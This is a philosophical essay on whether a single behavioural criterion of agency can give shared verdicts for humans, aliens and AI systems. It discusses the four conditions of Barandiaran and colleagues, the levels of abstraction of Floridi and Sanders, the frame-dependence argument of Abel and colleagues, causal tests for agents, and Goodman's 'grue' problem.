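# Can One Behavioural Criterion for Agency Hold for Humans, Aliens and Artificial Systems?

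## What it would mean for a criterion of agency to be universal

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, rather than only being moved by them. People and dogs are the usual examples, and a rock is the usual contrast. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all use the word, but they disagree about its details and about how simple an agent can be. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) observed that biology has no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

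People disagree about whether a household thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off, is an agent. The first edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls it one, because the book applies the word to anything that acts in an environment. It adds that the thermostat has built-in preferences, such as keeping the people in the room comfortable, even if it arguably does not know that it has them. In the online discussion *Do we have a clear idea what we mean when I say agent?*, a commenter thought that an air conditioner that cools rooms to 22°C whenever people are likely to be in them was not an agent. The two writers disagree because they use different rules for deciding whether a device's behaviour makes it an agent, not because either is mistaken about how the device works. Learning more about thermostats would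 not show them which rule to prefer.

A behavioural criterion is a rule for deciding whether something is an agent from what it observably does, including how it responds when someone changes its situation. These responses matter because a single stretch of behaviour can look the same with or without a goal behind it. A heater on a thermostat and a heater on a timer may behave identically until somebody opens a window. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, quotes the philosopher Denis Walsh on the pattern to look for, which is that the means vary systematically with the starting conditions while the goal stays fixed. The thermostat shows this pattern, since the heater runs longer in cold weather, but this leaves open whether the pattern is enough for agency.

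### Four conditions for agency

Many later writers start from *Defining Agency* (2009), in which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed the definitions then current in robotics and biology. Most of these definitions relied on words such as "action" and "goal" that themselves needed defining. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reduced them to the idea of a system that acts of its own accord in a particular setting, guided by goals or norms. They turned this idea into three conditions, which they considered necessary and jointly sufficient: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own action, and adjusts its action to goals or norms. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) divides the last condition into having goals or norms and adjusting action to them.

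Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by continually rebuilding its membrane. A boundary drawn by an observer would be trivial, because an observer can draw one around anything, such as the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp that make up a "workplace" if someone finds it useful to say so. And if an agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on without end.

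Being the source of action is harder to pin down. It cannot simply mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do not capture it well either: someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. The authors' solution uses two coupled equations and a third that breaks the symmetry between them. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions under which the two interact:

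dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

In the first two lines, the system and environment have equal status. The third adds that, during some interval T, the system's own state changes some of the conditions of the interaction. The diver's muscles do this when they push the diver off the rock into free fall. From then on, gravity acts on the diver as it would on someone who fell.

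The condition about norms deals with cases such as the tremors of Parkinson's disease. These movements originate in the person's own body, but people do not ordinarily count them as things she does. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, the tremors lack a standard by which they could succeed or fail. Planets also lack one, because they cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. An organism has at least one, since it falls apart if it stops regulating its exchanges with the world. In the basic case, adjusting action to a norm means changing those exchanges in a way that helps keep the system's own processes going.

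The authors gave their own verdicts on five cases, treating norms and adjustment as one condition:

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the interaction | Follows its own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
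| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rock does not qualify as an agent. It has a surface, and chemical bonds hold it together, but Barandiaran points out that such structures generate no varying internal states by themselves and can do no work. A rock also cannot roll downhill wrongly. An observer can still describe it as having the goal of reaching the bottom. This is one reason Abel and colleagues hold that every verdict about agency depends on a frame, which is the set of choices an observer makes beforehand about boundaries, causes, goals and adaptation.

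The thermostat does better, since it responds to the room and alters the heating. *Defining Agency* does not discuss thermostats, but its remarks on clocks and robots apply to them too. Screws and wires hold the parts together, and whether the heater counts as part of "the thermostat" depends on somebody's purposes. The target of 20°C is also the householder's, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which satisfies only norms from outside is not a model of agency. The sceptics described in *Machine Intentions* raise a similar objection to artefacts in general, asking how a machine could act of its own accord if its design specification completely determines its purpose. The textbook accepts that an agent's preferences are often its designer's but still attributes preferences to the thermostat. Much of the disagreement among people who think that an agent must have goals is therefore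 about whether a goal supplied by someone else counts.

A bacterium climbing a sugar gradient meets all four conditions, because it steers itself towards the food that keeps its metabolism running. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this a widely accepted paradigm of agency, but not everyone accepts it. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, regards talk of an organism's "decisions" as shorthand for a mechanism. Many philosophers of action also require more for agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard conception as the capacity to act intentionally. Donald Davidson, whose work did much to establish that conception, thought that the beliefs and desires needed for intentional action require language, which would rule out both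 bacteria and dogs.

A person counts as an agent on either account, but not in everything her body does. The definition in *Defining Agency* applies to a system relative to a particular interaction with its environment, so someone who lifts a cup with a trembling hand is an agent with respect to the lifting but not the trembling.

It is less clear whether a machine could ever meet the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the 2009 account as requiring metabolism, which would exclude artificial systems. The 2009 paper seems more permissive. It says that living organisation is not necessary for agency and that self-sustaining networks might consist of habits or patterns of brain activity. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* likewise notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive.

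These conditions are not purely behavioural as they stand. Barandiaran and colleagues think that attributing agency from behaviour alone, if it is possible at all, is less well grounded than attributing it from a study of the system's internal organisation. An outside observer can detect some of the relevant differences by intervening on the system, provided that she watches for more than movement. For example, a thermostat disconnected from its heater stays intact, whereas a bacterium that can find no food eventually stops repairing itself.

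Agency is also distinct from consciousness. The biologist Sonia Sultan told Quanta Magazine that the agency she attributes to organisms involves "neither conscious desire nor intentionality", and someone who agrees with her can call a bacterium an agent without supposing it feels anything. Agency is distinct from moral responsibility too. A dog that steals a sausage is pursuing a goal, but few people now would hold it morally responsible for the theft. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and says that philosophical discussions of morality and free will typically assume the fourth.

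### Three senses of "universal"

A criterion has *universal application* if it classifies any system as an agent or not, whatever the system is made of. For example, a criterion that counts only users of human language as agents still applies to rocks and rivers, which it classifies as non-agents. A criterion gives *shared verdicts* if observers of any origin who apply it reach the same verdicts. It is open to *independent discovery* if observers with no contact with humans would arrive at it by themselves.

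Universal application is much the easiest of these to achieve. Suppose an agent is defined as anything the observer would apologise to after bumping into it. Observers could apply this rule to every object in the universe, but polite and impolite observers would disagree about dogs, and beings without the custom of apologising would hardly think of the rule. A similar disagreement can arise with the textbook's definitions. The textbook counts everything that acts in an environment as an agent, including the wind and gravity, and then distinguishes "purposive" agents, which have preferences. It treats whether a dog is purposive as a modelling assumption, appropriate in some applications and not in others, so two modellers can apply the distinction to the same dog and reach different answers.

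Observers can reach the same verdicts with a criterion that they would not have discovered independently. Under another invented rule, a thing is an agent if, after being warmed by one degree, it returns to within a tenth of a degree of its earlier temperature within an hour. Because the rule is so precise, anyone who knows what a degree and an hour are can run the test and should get the same results. It is very unlikely that anyone else would invent this rule, and it is not a good criterion either, since a pebble in cool air may pass. Independent discovery can also occur without shared verdicts. For instance, two peoples who had never met might both define agents as "things that move by themselves" but disagree about whether rivers are agents.

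Barandiaran and colleagues pursue a demanding version of the first two aims. Ideally, they write, one could apply their definition almost automatically to a mathematical model, without knowing what its variables represent, to identify the system and its norms and determine whether it is acting as an agent. They concede that their definition is not yet complete.

### Cultural origin and cultural dependence

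A criterion has a *cultural origin* if people first drew it up from the practices of some human group. It has *cultural dependence* if its verdicts would change if those practices were different. A criterion can have a cultural origin without cultural dependence. In 1812 the German mineralogist Friedrich Mohs ranked minerals by which ones scratch which others. His scale comes from a particular time and place, but its rankings don't depend on culture, because quartz scratches calcite whoever is holding it. The criterion for being a weed does depend on culture, because a weed is a plant that gardeners do not want, and the list of weeds would change if gardeners changed their minds.

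The cultural origin of existing criteria of agency is easy to document. Barandiaran and colleagues say they based their analysis on common usage, partly to avoid a definition at odds with intuition. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that the meaning of "agency" comes from how people talk to and about one another, in a vocabulary of beliefs, intentions and deliberation. Concluding from this origin that the criteria are culturally dependent would require a further argument.

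Local habits of speech could influence what a criterion counts as an agent, because writers check a proposed criterion against paradigm cases, the examples that everyone in a group already calls agents. Philosophers have traditionally used competent adult humans. *Why people are atypical agents* argues that insects and other simple systems governed by feedback would serve better, and that people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are. A writer who begins with adult humans may well require deliberation, while one who begins with insects has no reason to. However, the final definition in *Defining Agency* refers to processes that depend on and sustain one another, and does not mention how people use the word "agent".

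Agreement between humans and non-human observers about which things are agents would not be enough to show that their criterion is independent of human custom. A visitor from another planet who studied English gardeners for long enough could learn to pick out weeds exactly as they do, but which plants count as weeds would still depend on what the gardeners want. We would therefore also need to know how the non-human observers came to agree with humans.

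Variation between human cultures is also distinct from variation between species. Two communities may disagree about whether a storm is an agent although their members have the same eyes, hands and lifespan. Another species has different senses. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of *E. coli*. A human observer sees the bacterium swim through a region of space, while the bacterium detects only a concentration that rises and falls over time. If all human cultures agreed about agents, the reason might be a shared human body, and creatures with other bodies might not agree. Disagreement between cultures could come from different beliefs about storms, even if the cultures share the same criterion.

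The main dispute is over whether a criterion written by humans can give shared verdicts without depending on human culture. Hardly anyone disputes its cultural origin, since humans wrote every criterion proposed so far, and applying it universally is not the difficulty. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) raises the closely related question of whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or a purely ascriptional term. Barandiaran holds that genuine agents exist as organisations that sustain themselves, and that a description in terms of agency can be correct or incorrect. On the opposite view, human habits of naming and sorting shape the choice of examples and of what to observe, and an outsider who reaches the same verdicts has learned a human custom. On intermediate views, observers agree once they have adopted the same frame, or once they find it useful to predict the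 same systems by treating them as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them, which Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Even people who accept shared verdicts disagree about independent discovery, because one can expect aliens to follow a human criterion easily and still doubt that they would have drawn it up themselves.

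## How the choice of observables decides what counts as an agent

Two people can watch the same object, record different things about it, and disagree about whether it is an agent. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) describe a way of stating exactly what an observer records, which they developed because they needed it to define agents.

An observable starts as a *typed variable*, which is a name together with the set of values it can take. For example, h might take any rational number. A typed variable becomes an *observable* when someone states which feature of the system it represents. If a researcher in Oxford uses h for people's heights in feet and a colleague in Rome uses h for their heights in metres, the two have the same typed variable but different observables, and a man recorded as 6 in Oxford is recorded as 1.83 in Rome. An observable need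 not be measurable, and it may belong to a conceptual model built purely for the analysis.

A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster might use colour, sweetness and acidity, while a buyer might use maker, vintage and price. Questions about sweetness can't be answered at the buyer's level.

A *behaviour* is a statement about the observables that is true of some combinations of values and false of others. For heights in feet, it might be 0 < h < 9. For four traffic lights at a crossroads, it would rule out all four being green. A system has a behaviour, in this sense, only at some level of abstraction, so we must choose the observables before we can apply a behavioural criterion of agency.

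### A rock, a pendulum and a learning program

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defines an agent, at a given level of abstraction, as a system of states and transitions with three properties. It is *interactive* if it can respond to a stimulus by changing state, *autonomous* if it can change state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which it changes state. These "guidelines for agenthood" do not mention goals, unlike the four conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues.

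Someone who looks at a rock for ten seconds with the naked eye, from ten metres away, will find it not interactive, because nothing she records about it changes. If she adds its temperature to her observables and watches for a day and a night, she will find that the rock warms in sunlight and later gives off the heat. Over a much longer period, it erodes. With these observations, the rock counts as interactive, though Floridi and Sanders do not call it autonomous or adaptable.

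In Floridi and Sanders's pendulum example, if the observer leaves out gravity and air resistance, a swinging pendulum seems to move without any stimulus, so it is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. If the observer includes air resistance, the pendulum becomes adaptable, presumably because each swing is now a little smaller than the last. Also including the whistling sound it makes in the air makes it interactive. Floridi and Sanders do not say that the pendulum stops being autonomous when these are added, so it now seems to meet all three conditions for being an agent.

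The third example is software that learns, such as a spam filter that changes how it sorts messages when its user corrects it. Someone who records only the program's exchanges with its surroundings will find it interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and hence an agent. Someone who can also read the code will see that it follows fixed rules, including rules for how to learn. Floridi and Sanders conclude that the program is not adaptable at this level.

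The verdicts on adaptability depend on more than the list of observables. A physicist who includes air resistance can describe the pendulum with a single equation:

d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt + (g/L) sin θ = 0

Here θ is the pendulum's angle, b the strength of the air resistance (divided by the pendulum's mass), g the acceleration due to gravity and L the pendulum's length. The equation stays the same while the swings shrink, so this observer would say that the pendulum's state changes but its rules do not. The spam filter raises the same problem. Its code stores numbers that record how suspicious each word is, and these numbers change as it learns. The filter's rules are fixed if these numbers are part of its state, but it is adaptable if they are part of its rules, even to someone who has read every line of the code. An observer therefore has to choose what to record and also decide what belongs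 to the state and what belongs to the rules. If following fixed rules ruled out adaptability, people described by the laws of physics that govern their brains would not be adaptable either.

Other writers have criticised both the examples and the criterion. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) calls the examples "particularly problematic", finds difficulties with all three properties and denies that there are any natural levels of abstraction. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare the user's view of a program with its designer's view. They argue that a program controlled by a table it cannot modify is distinguishable from a human in the designer's view, and is not a moral agent. Their argument is about the more demanding notion of moral agency, but they give priority to the observer who knows more about the program. Himma, in *Artificial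 agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, counts something as an agent only if it is an intentional being that performs acts. Dogs qualify, but trees do not, because growing leaves is not an act. On his view, adding observables to the pendulum would never make it an agent unless one of them revealed an intention.

### Whether some levels are better than others

Floridi and Sanders think some levels are better than others, even when observers state which one they are using. They call this position "pluralism without relativism" and propose three ways of ranking levels: by how well they cohere with one another, by how fully they use the same data, and by how well they meet the explanatory and predictive requirements of the task.

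Coherence rules out some combinations of levels. Suppose one engineer records a traffic light's colour and another records its wavelength. Their descriptions cohere only if every wavelength that the light emits falls in the band for red, amber or green. If the second engineer measured ultraviolet light, at least one of the descriptions would have to change. The two views of the rock do cohere, because the observer who watches for ten seconds doesn't record temperature, so no temperature reading could be inconsistent with her description.

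Ranking levels by how much data they use leads to two verdicts about agency that few people would want to accept together. The pendulum counts as an agent because its fullest description includes air resistance and sound, while the learning program is a non-agent because its fullest description includes the code.

The remaining test depends on what the observer is trying to do. A user can predict fairly well how the spam filter will treat tomorrow's messages by thinking of it as something that learns from corrections, while a programmer looking for a fault needs the code. Each can have good reasons for preferring one level, and each can be wrong about which level best serves their purpose. So the levels are not all equally good, but this test does not pick out one that everyone should use whatever their purpose. Floridi and Sanders leave open why certain levels appear to be privileged, including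 "folk psychology", the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires.

### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues go further, calling the choices that make up an observer's frame arbitrary. They argue that every verdict on agency depends on such choices because each of the four conditions for agency requires its own.

They start with the boundary. Their claim is that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that important facts about an agent can change with the one chosen. They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person wields a stick. Depending on what she is doing, the stick can count as part of the person who acts and perceives, or as an object outside her. Computer programs offer even more options. For a program that learns with a neural network, a boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator,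 or only the last few layers. Nan Jiang, whose work they cite, showed that the best policy for such a program can depend on where the boundary goes. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

One could reply that a person and a person with a stick are two different systems, so different verdicts about them would not conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone. They do not discuss another reply, which the account of Barandiaran and colleagues suggests. A living body repairs its own skin but not a stick, so an observer could find the boundary by checking what the system maintains. She would still have to choose which materials to follow and for how long.

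### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

An agent must also be the source of its own action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's flapping seems to originate in the bird. Abel and colleagues make this more precise with a causal test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). A system passes the test if it would act differently had it learned that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

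The main worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

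going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. This swaps the two chances, so a mouse that wants cheese should start going left once it has had enough trials to notice the change. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose.

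Further interventions distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the experimenters make the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would indicate that its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If they instead make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up, and the mouse stops responding to the location of the cheese, then its earlier responses depended on what its choice could achieve.

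Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that agents always make the best available choice and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Few experiments on animals could meet these assumptions. The system must also be able to detect the interventions. An experimenter can tell a person that a lever now does something else, but a mouse has to find out by trial and error. A tester who didn't know how an unfamiliar creature learned might wrongly conclude that it was not an agent.

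The test gives two answers about the thermostat, depending on what we count as part of the system. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that when a program learns by trial and error and then stops learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not. The same reasoning might apply to the bacterium that swims towards food. If swimming began to carry it away from food, a single bacterium might be unable to adjust, although a population could evolve to do so.

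Even when everyone agrees about the system and the experiments, the results depend on which variables are in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. Three modellers who include different variables get different results:

| Variables in the model | Decision | What the decision aims at |
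|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | The right kind of thermometer |

Both results are true of the same design process, because the rule for the thermometer describes something different in each model. In the model with all three variables, it describes how a blueprint becomes an instrument. In the model without the blueprint, it describes which instruments people produce, and this does change if people start to measure temperature on a different scale.

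The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, since the actor aims to follow the critic's advice and the critic aims to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent, which aims at reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, but a model can still be mistaken even though the number of agents depends on the variables. They reject a third model, in which the critic is an agent but the actor is not, because it wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward.

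Kenton and colleagues also give advice on choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and its possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping. No variable's value should make another's logically impossible. Observers from any background could follow these rules. But Kenton and colleagues also recommend variables that represent aspects of the environment "that we are concerned with", and different observers may be concerned with different things.

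### Why a reward of zero fits any behaviour

Requiring an agent to have a goal raises a different difficulty, because an observer can find a goal for anything. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, which someone could describe as its goal. Someone could even say that a rock has the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues claim that for nearly all systems, whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

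Their most general example comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trying to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The total reward that a policy π can expect is often written as:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If every reward is zero, V(π) is zero for every policy, so every policy is optimal. An observer can then say that a mouse, a rock or a thermostat is perfectly pursuing a reward of zero, whatever it does. Abel and colleagues trace this result to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000 on inferring a system's rewards from its behaviour.

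The zero reward fits every behaviour, so it gives no reason to expect the mouse to go right instead of left. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese predicts that it will go right, and that it will change direction when the cheese moves. This difference is a good reason to prefer the cheese hypothesis, and the same reasoning applies to machines and anything else.

Interventions can also exclude the zero reward if one assumes, as Kenton and colleagues do in their proof, that an agent which finds several policies equally good always picks the same one. An agent with a zero reward would find all policies equally good in every situation, so it would never change its policy. If the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves, it is not a zero-reward agent.

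Another approach makes assumptions about how systems choose. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to infer rewards from behaviour. In simple cases, their approach implies that a system is more likely to choose options with higher rewards and equally likely to choose options with equal rewards. Under a zero reward, the mouse should go right in about half of its trials. If it goes right in 95 trials out of 100, the zero reward fits badly.

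Armstrong and Mindermann, whom Abel and colleagues cite, concluded in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to work out what irrational agents want. A mouse that wants cheese and always makes the better choice behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid cheese and always makes the worse choice, and neither description is much simpler than the other.

As Abel and colleagues point out, all these solutions rely on something besides the observed behaviour, but that does not make the additions arbitrary. Scientists in every field prefer hypotheses that rule something out, and if this preference were only a convention, they would have to give up much more than the concept of agency.

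The last condition, that an agent adapts its actions to its goals, needs a standard for what counts as adapting. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A program that always turns left when its input is red and right when its input is green adapts by a generous standard, because its output changes with its input. By a stricter standard it does not adapt, because it always responds to the same colour in the same way. Abel and colleagues claim that many systems are adaptive in at least one frame and not adaptive in another. The pendulum and the spam filter raised a similar problem, because the verdict depended on what the observer counted as a change of rule.

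### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all four claims are true, they do not by themselves show that agency depends on the frame, because a combination of conditions can have the same answer in every frame even if each condition does not. For example, whether a tree is to the left of a house depends on where one stands, and so does whether it is to the right, but the tree is never both from the same spot.

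The missing step is easy to supply for some systems. If the spam filter meets all four conditions in one frame, we can change only the standard for adaptation, so that learning by a fixed procedure no longer counts. The filter is then no longer an agent, so its agency depends on the frame. However, the new frame might be worse, in which case this result would tell us little about the filter, just as defining "heavy" to include feathers would tell us little about feathers.

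The four claims also vary in strength. Abel and colleagues make their claims about boundaries and goals for nearly all agents or systems, and their claim about adaptation for many. They claim only that, in some cases, two plausible choices of variables give different answers about the source of action. All plausible frames could therefore still agree on some systems, perhaps including a healthy adult human.

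Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also write of plausible boundaries and plausible variables, which suggests that others are implausible. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but mention the possibility of developing Dennett's intentional stance into a rule that favours frames with more predictive or explanatory power. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim to later work. They make a good case that a verdict about agency should come with a statement of the frame, but a weaker case that nothing favours one frame over another.

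### Velocity as a comparison

Velocity depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Nobody takes this to mean that velocity is a matter of taste, since there is a rule for converting one number into the other:

v′ = v − u

In this rule, v is the passenger's velocity in one frame, u is the velocity of a second frame relative to the first, and v′ is the passenger's velocity in the second frame. At speeds close to that of light, we have to divide the right-hand side by 1 − uv/c², where c is the speed of light. The rule works in both directions. Someone on the platform who knows the train's speed can work out the passenger's velocity as measured on the train, without looking at the passenger again.

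Some levels of abstraction convert in both directions without loss, as feet and metres do. Others convert in only one direction. An engineer can tell from a traffic light's wavelength that it is red, but cannot recover the exact wavelength from the colour alone. Some levels do not convert at all, and Floridi and Sanders think this may be true of the wine taster's level and the wine buyer's.

Verdicts about agency seem to convert from one frame to another in one direction at best. A programmer who has the spam filter's code can run it, see what a user would see, and work out that the user would call it adaptable, but the user cannot work out the code from the filter's behaviour. Similarly, the modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings can explain what the other two modellers will find, but they lack the information to explain what she will find.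 Both conversions require a detailed model of the system, because the verdict "agent" and a description of the two frames are not enough. In the train example, by contrast, the number 31 and the speed of the train are enough to work out the passenger's velocity in the other frame.

Observers who cannot convert each other's verdicts may still combine what they know. Floridi and Sanders imagine someone who sees only which column of a chessboard each piece is in. To her, a rook moving straight up the board seems to stand still, and captures seem to happen almost at random. Someone who sees only the rows is equally confused, but together they can reconstruct the whole game. Two observers with different frames for agency might likewise build a more detailed model from which each could derive the other's verdict, if they were willing to share their data.

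A general rule for moving between frames would need an account of when a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one. Kenton and colleagues work through an example of removing variables from a model but leave the general problem to future research. Causality researchers have studied the related question of when an intervention on a coarse model has the same result as the corresponding intervention on a detailed one. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) cites this work as well as Abel and colleagues. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to choices about what counts as outside the system, which features count as objects and how far ahead to look. It treats these choices as part of specifying the system's description, "not an arbitrary observer effect", and takes the more cautious approach of comparing systems only under matching choices. This makes comparisons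 fair but does not convert verdicts from one set of choices to another.

Standards are harder to convert than descriptions. If two observers measure adaptation on the same scale, anything that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. But one observer might look for changes in a system's rules and the other for success in unfamiliar surroundings, and there is no formula for converting one measure into the other.

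The example of velocity suggests that frame-dependence need not make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system, as an objection from 2026 claims it does. The passenger's speed of 31 metres per second relative to the ground is a fact about the passenger and the ground, and people on the train can accept it. Similarly, the user and the programmer can both accept that the spam filter is adaptable at the user's level, whichever level they prefer. Observers of any origin could in principle agree on verdicts that specify the frame, though they might still choose different frames and so disagree about which things to call agents.

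Whether such a disagreement would be cultural depends on why they chose those frames. The spam filter's users choose theirs because they cannot see the code, and anyone from any culture who could not see it would be in the same position. Wine tasters look for sweetness and acidity partly because human tongues detect them, but the list on their tasting sheets also comes from a tradition of drinking wine.

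## The argument from human naming and categorisation

Some writers suspect that every criterion of agency, like the wine taster's list, owes something to a local tradition, and that this affects its verdicts. Their suspicion can take the form of an argument:

1. A behavioural criterion of agency needs a chosen set of observables.
2. People check their choice of observables against paradigm cases.
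3. The paradigm cases are things that some human group already calls agents.
4. Other groups, or other species, could name and sort things differently.
5. Therefore, the criterion's verdicts depend on human practice.

This argument is a reconstruction, and several writers who accept parts of it would reject its conclusion. Floridi and Sanders accept premise 1, because they think a system has a behaviour only at some level of abstraction, but they are not relativists. Barandiaran and colleagues do what premise 2 describes when they test their definition on cases such as Parkinson's tremors, but they think the finished definition picks out something real.

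Premise 3 has some historical support. Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, writes that the typical agent in the Western intellectual tradition is a single person pursuing goals throughout her competent adult life, and that this idea changed little from Aristotle to Kant. This choice of example matters because, as Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency*, philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds of agency.

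Premise 4 requires only that other ways of sorting are possible, however much or little actual cultures differ. The anthropologist Laura Ahearn went further in 2001, urging researchers to study how agency is "socioculturally mediated in particular times and places" instead of measuring it. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, quote her with approval and come closest to accepting the whole argument.

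### Goodman's "grue"

People who agree about all the paradigm cases may still disagree about which rule those cases illustrate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how general this problem is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations make different predictions about an emerald first dug up in 2051.

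Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word artificial, because whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. He defined a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2050, or green and not examined before then. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because people have relied on it in so many past predictions, an advantage he called entrenchment.

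The same thing happens with agents, and without any artificial words. Suppose a group's paradigm cases are a person, a dog and a bee, and its standard non-agents are a rock and a puddle. At least three simple rules fit all five:

| Rule | Person, dog, bee | Rock, puddle | Thermostat with its heater | Oak tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensates for disturbances | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consists of living cells | Yes | No | No | Yes |
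| Travels under its own power | Yes | No | No | No |

The group cannot decide what to conclude about the thermostat and the oak from the examples alone. It needs some other basis for choosing one rule over the others, and Goodman would say that basis is the group's linguistic habits.

This is weaker support for the argument than it may appear, because grue-like alternatives exist for every concept, including mass and electric charge. If their existence made agency depend on culture, physics would depend on culture in the same way, and agency would pose no special problem. Some philosophers accept that physics does depend on culture, and Goodman himself later wrote of people making worlds by describing them. But grue cannot show that agency depends on culture in a way that minerals do not.

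It is also doubtful that our preference for green comes from language. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection gave humans an innate sense of which things are similar, because animals that group things badly tend to die before they reproduce. If he was right, the preference belongs to our species rather than to a culture, and we have it because it helped our ancestors make predictions.

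### Agency as something people confer

Some writers think agency depends on human practice for the simpler reason that people confer it on one another. A woman is a licensed driver because of how an authority treats her, so nobody could discover that she is one by examining her body. Timaite and Castelle similarly describe agency as a determination that emerges from social interactions and can change with the observer or the legal setting, rather than as a property located in an individual. They draw on the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who write of "social licensing" and say that only some entities can grant agency.

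Timaite and Castelle's evidence comes partly from comparing definitions of agency. The linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability consists of being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions that researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics published in the 1990s. All six included control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation, and only his included any part of accountability, namely duty.

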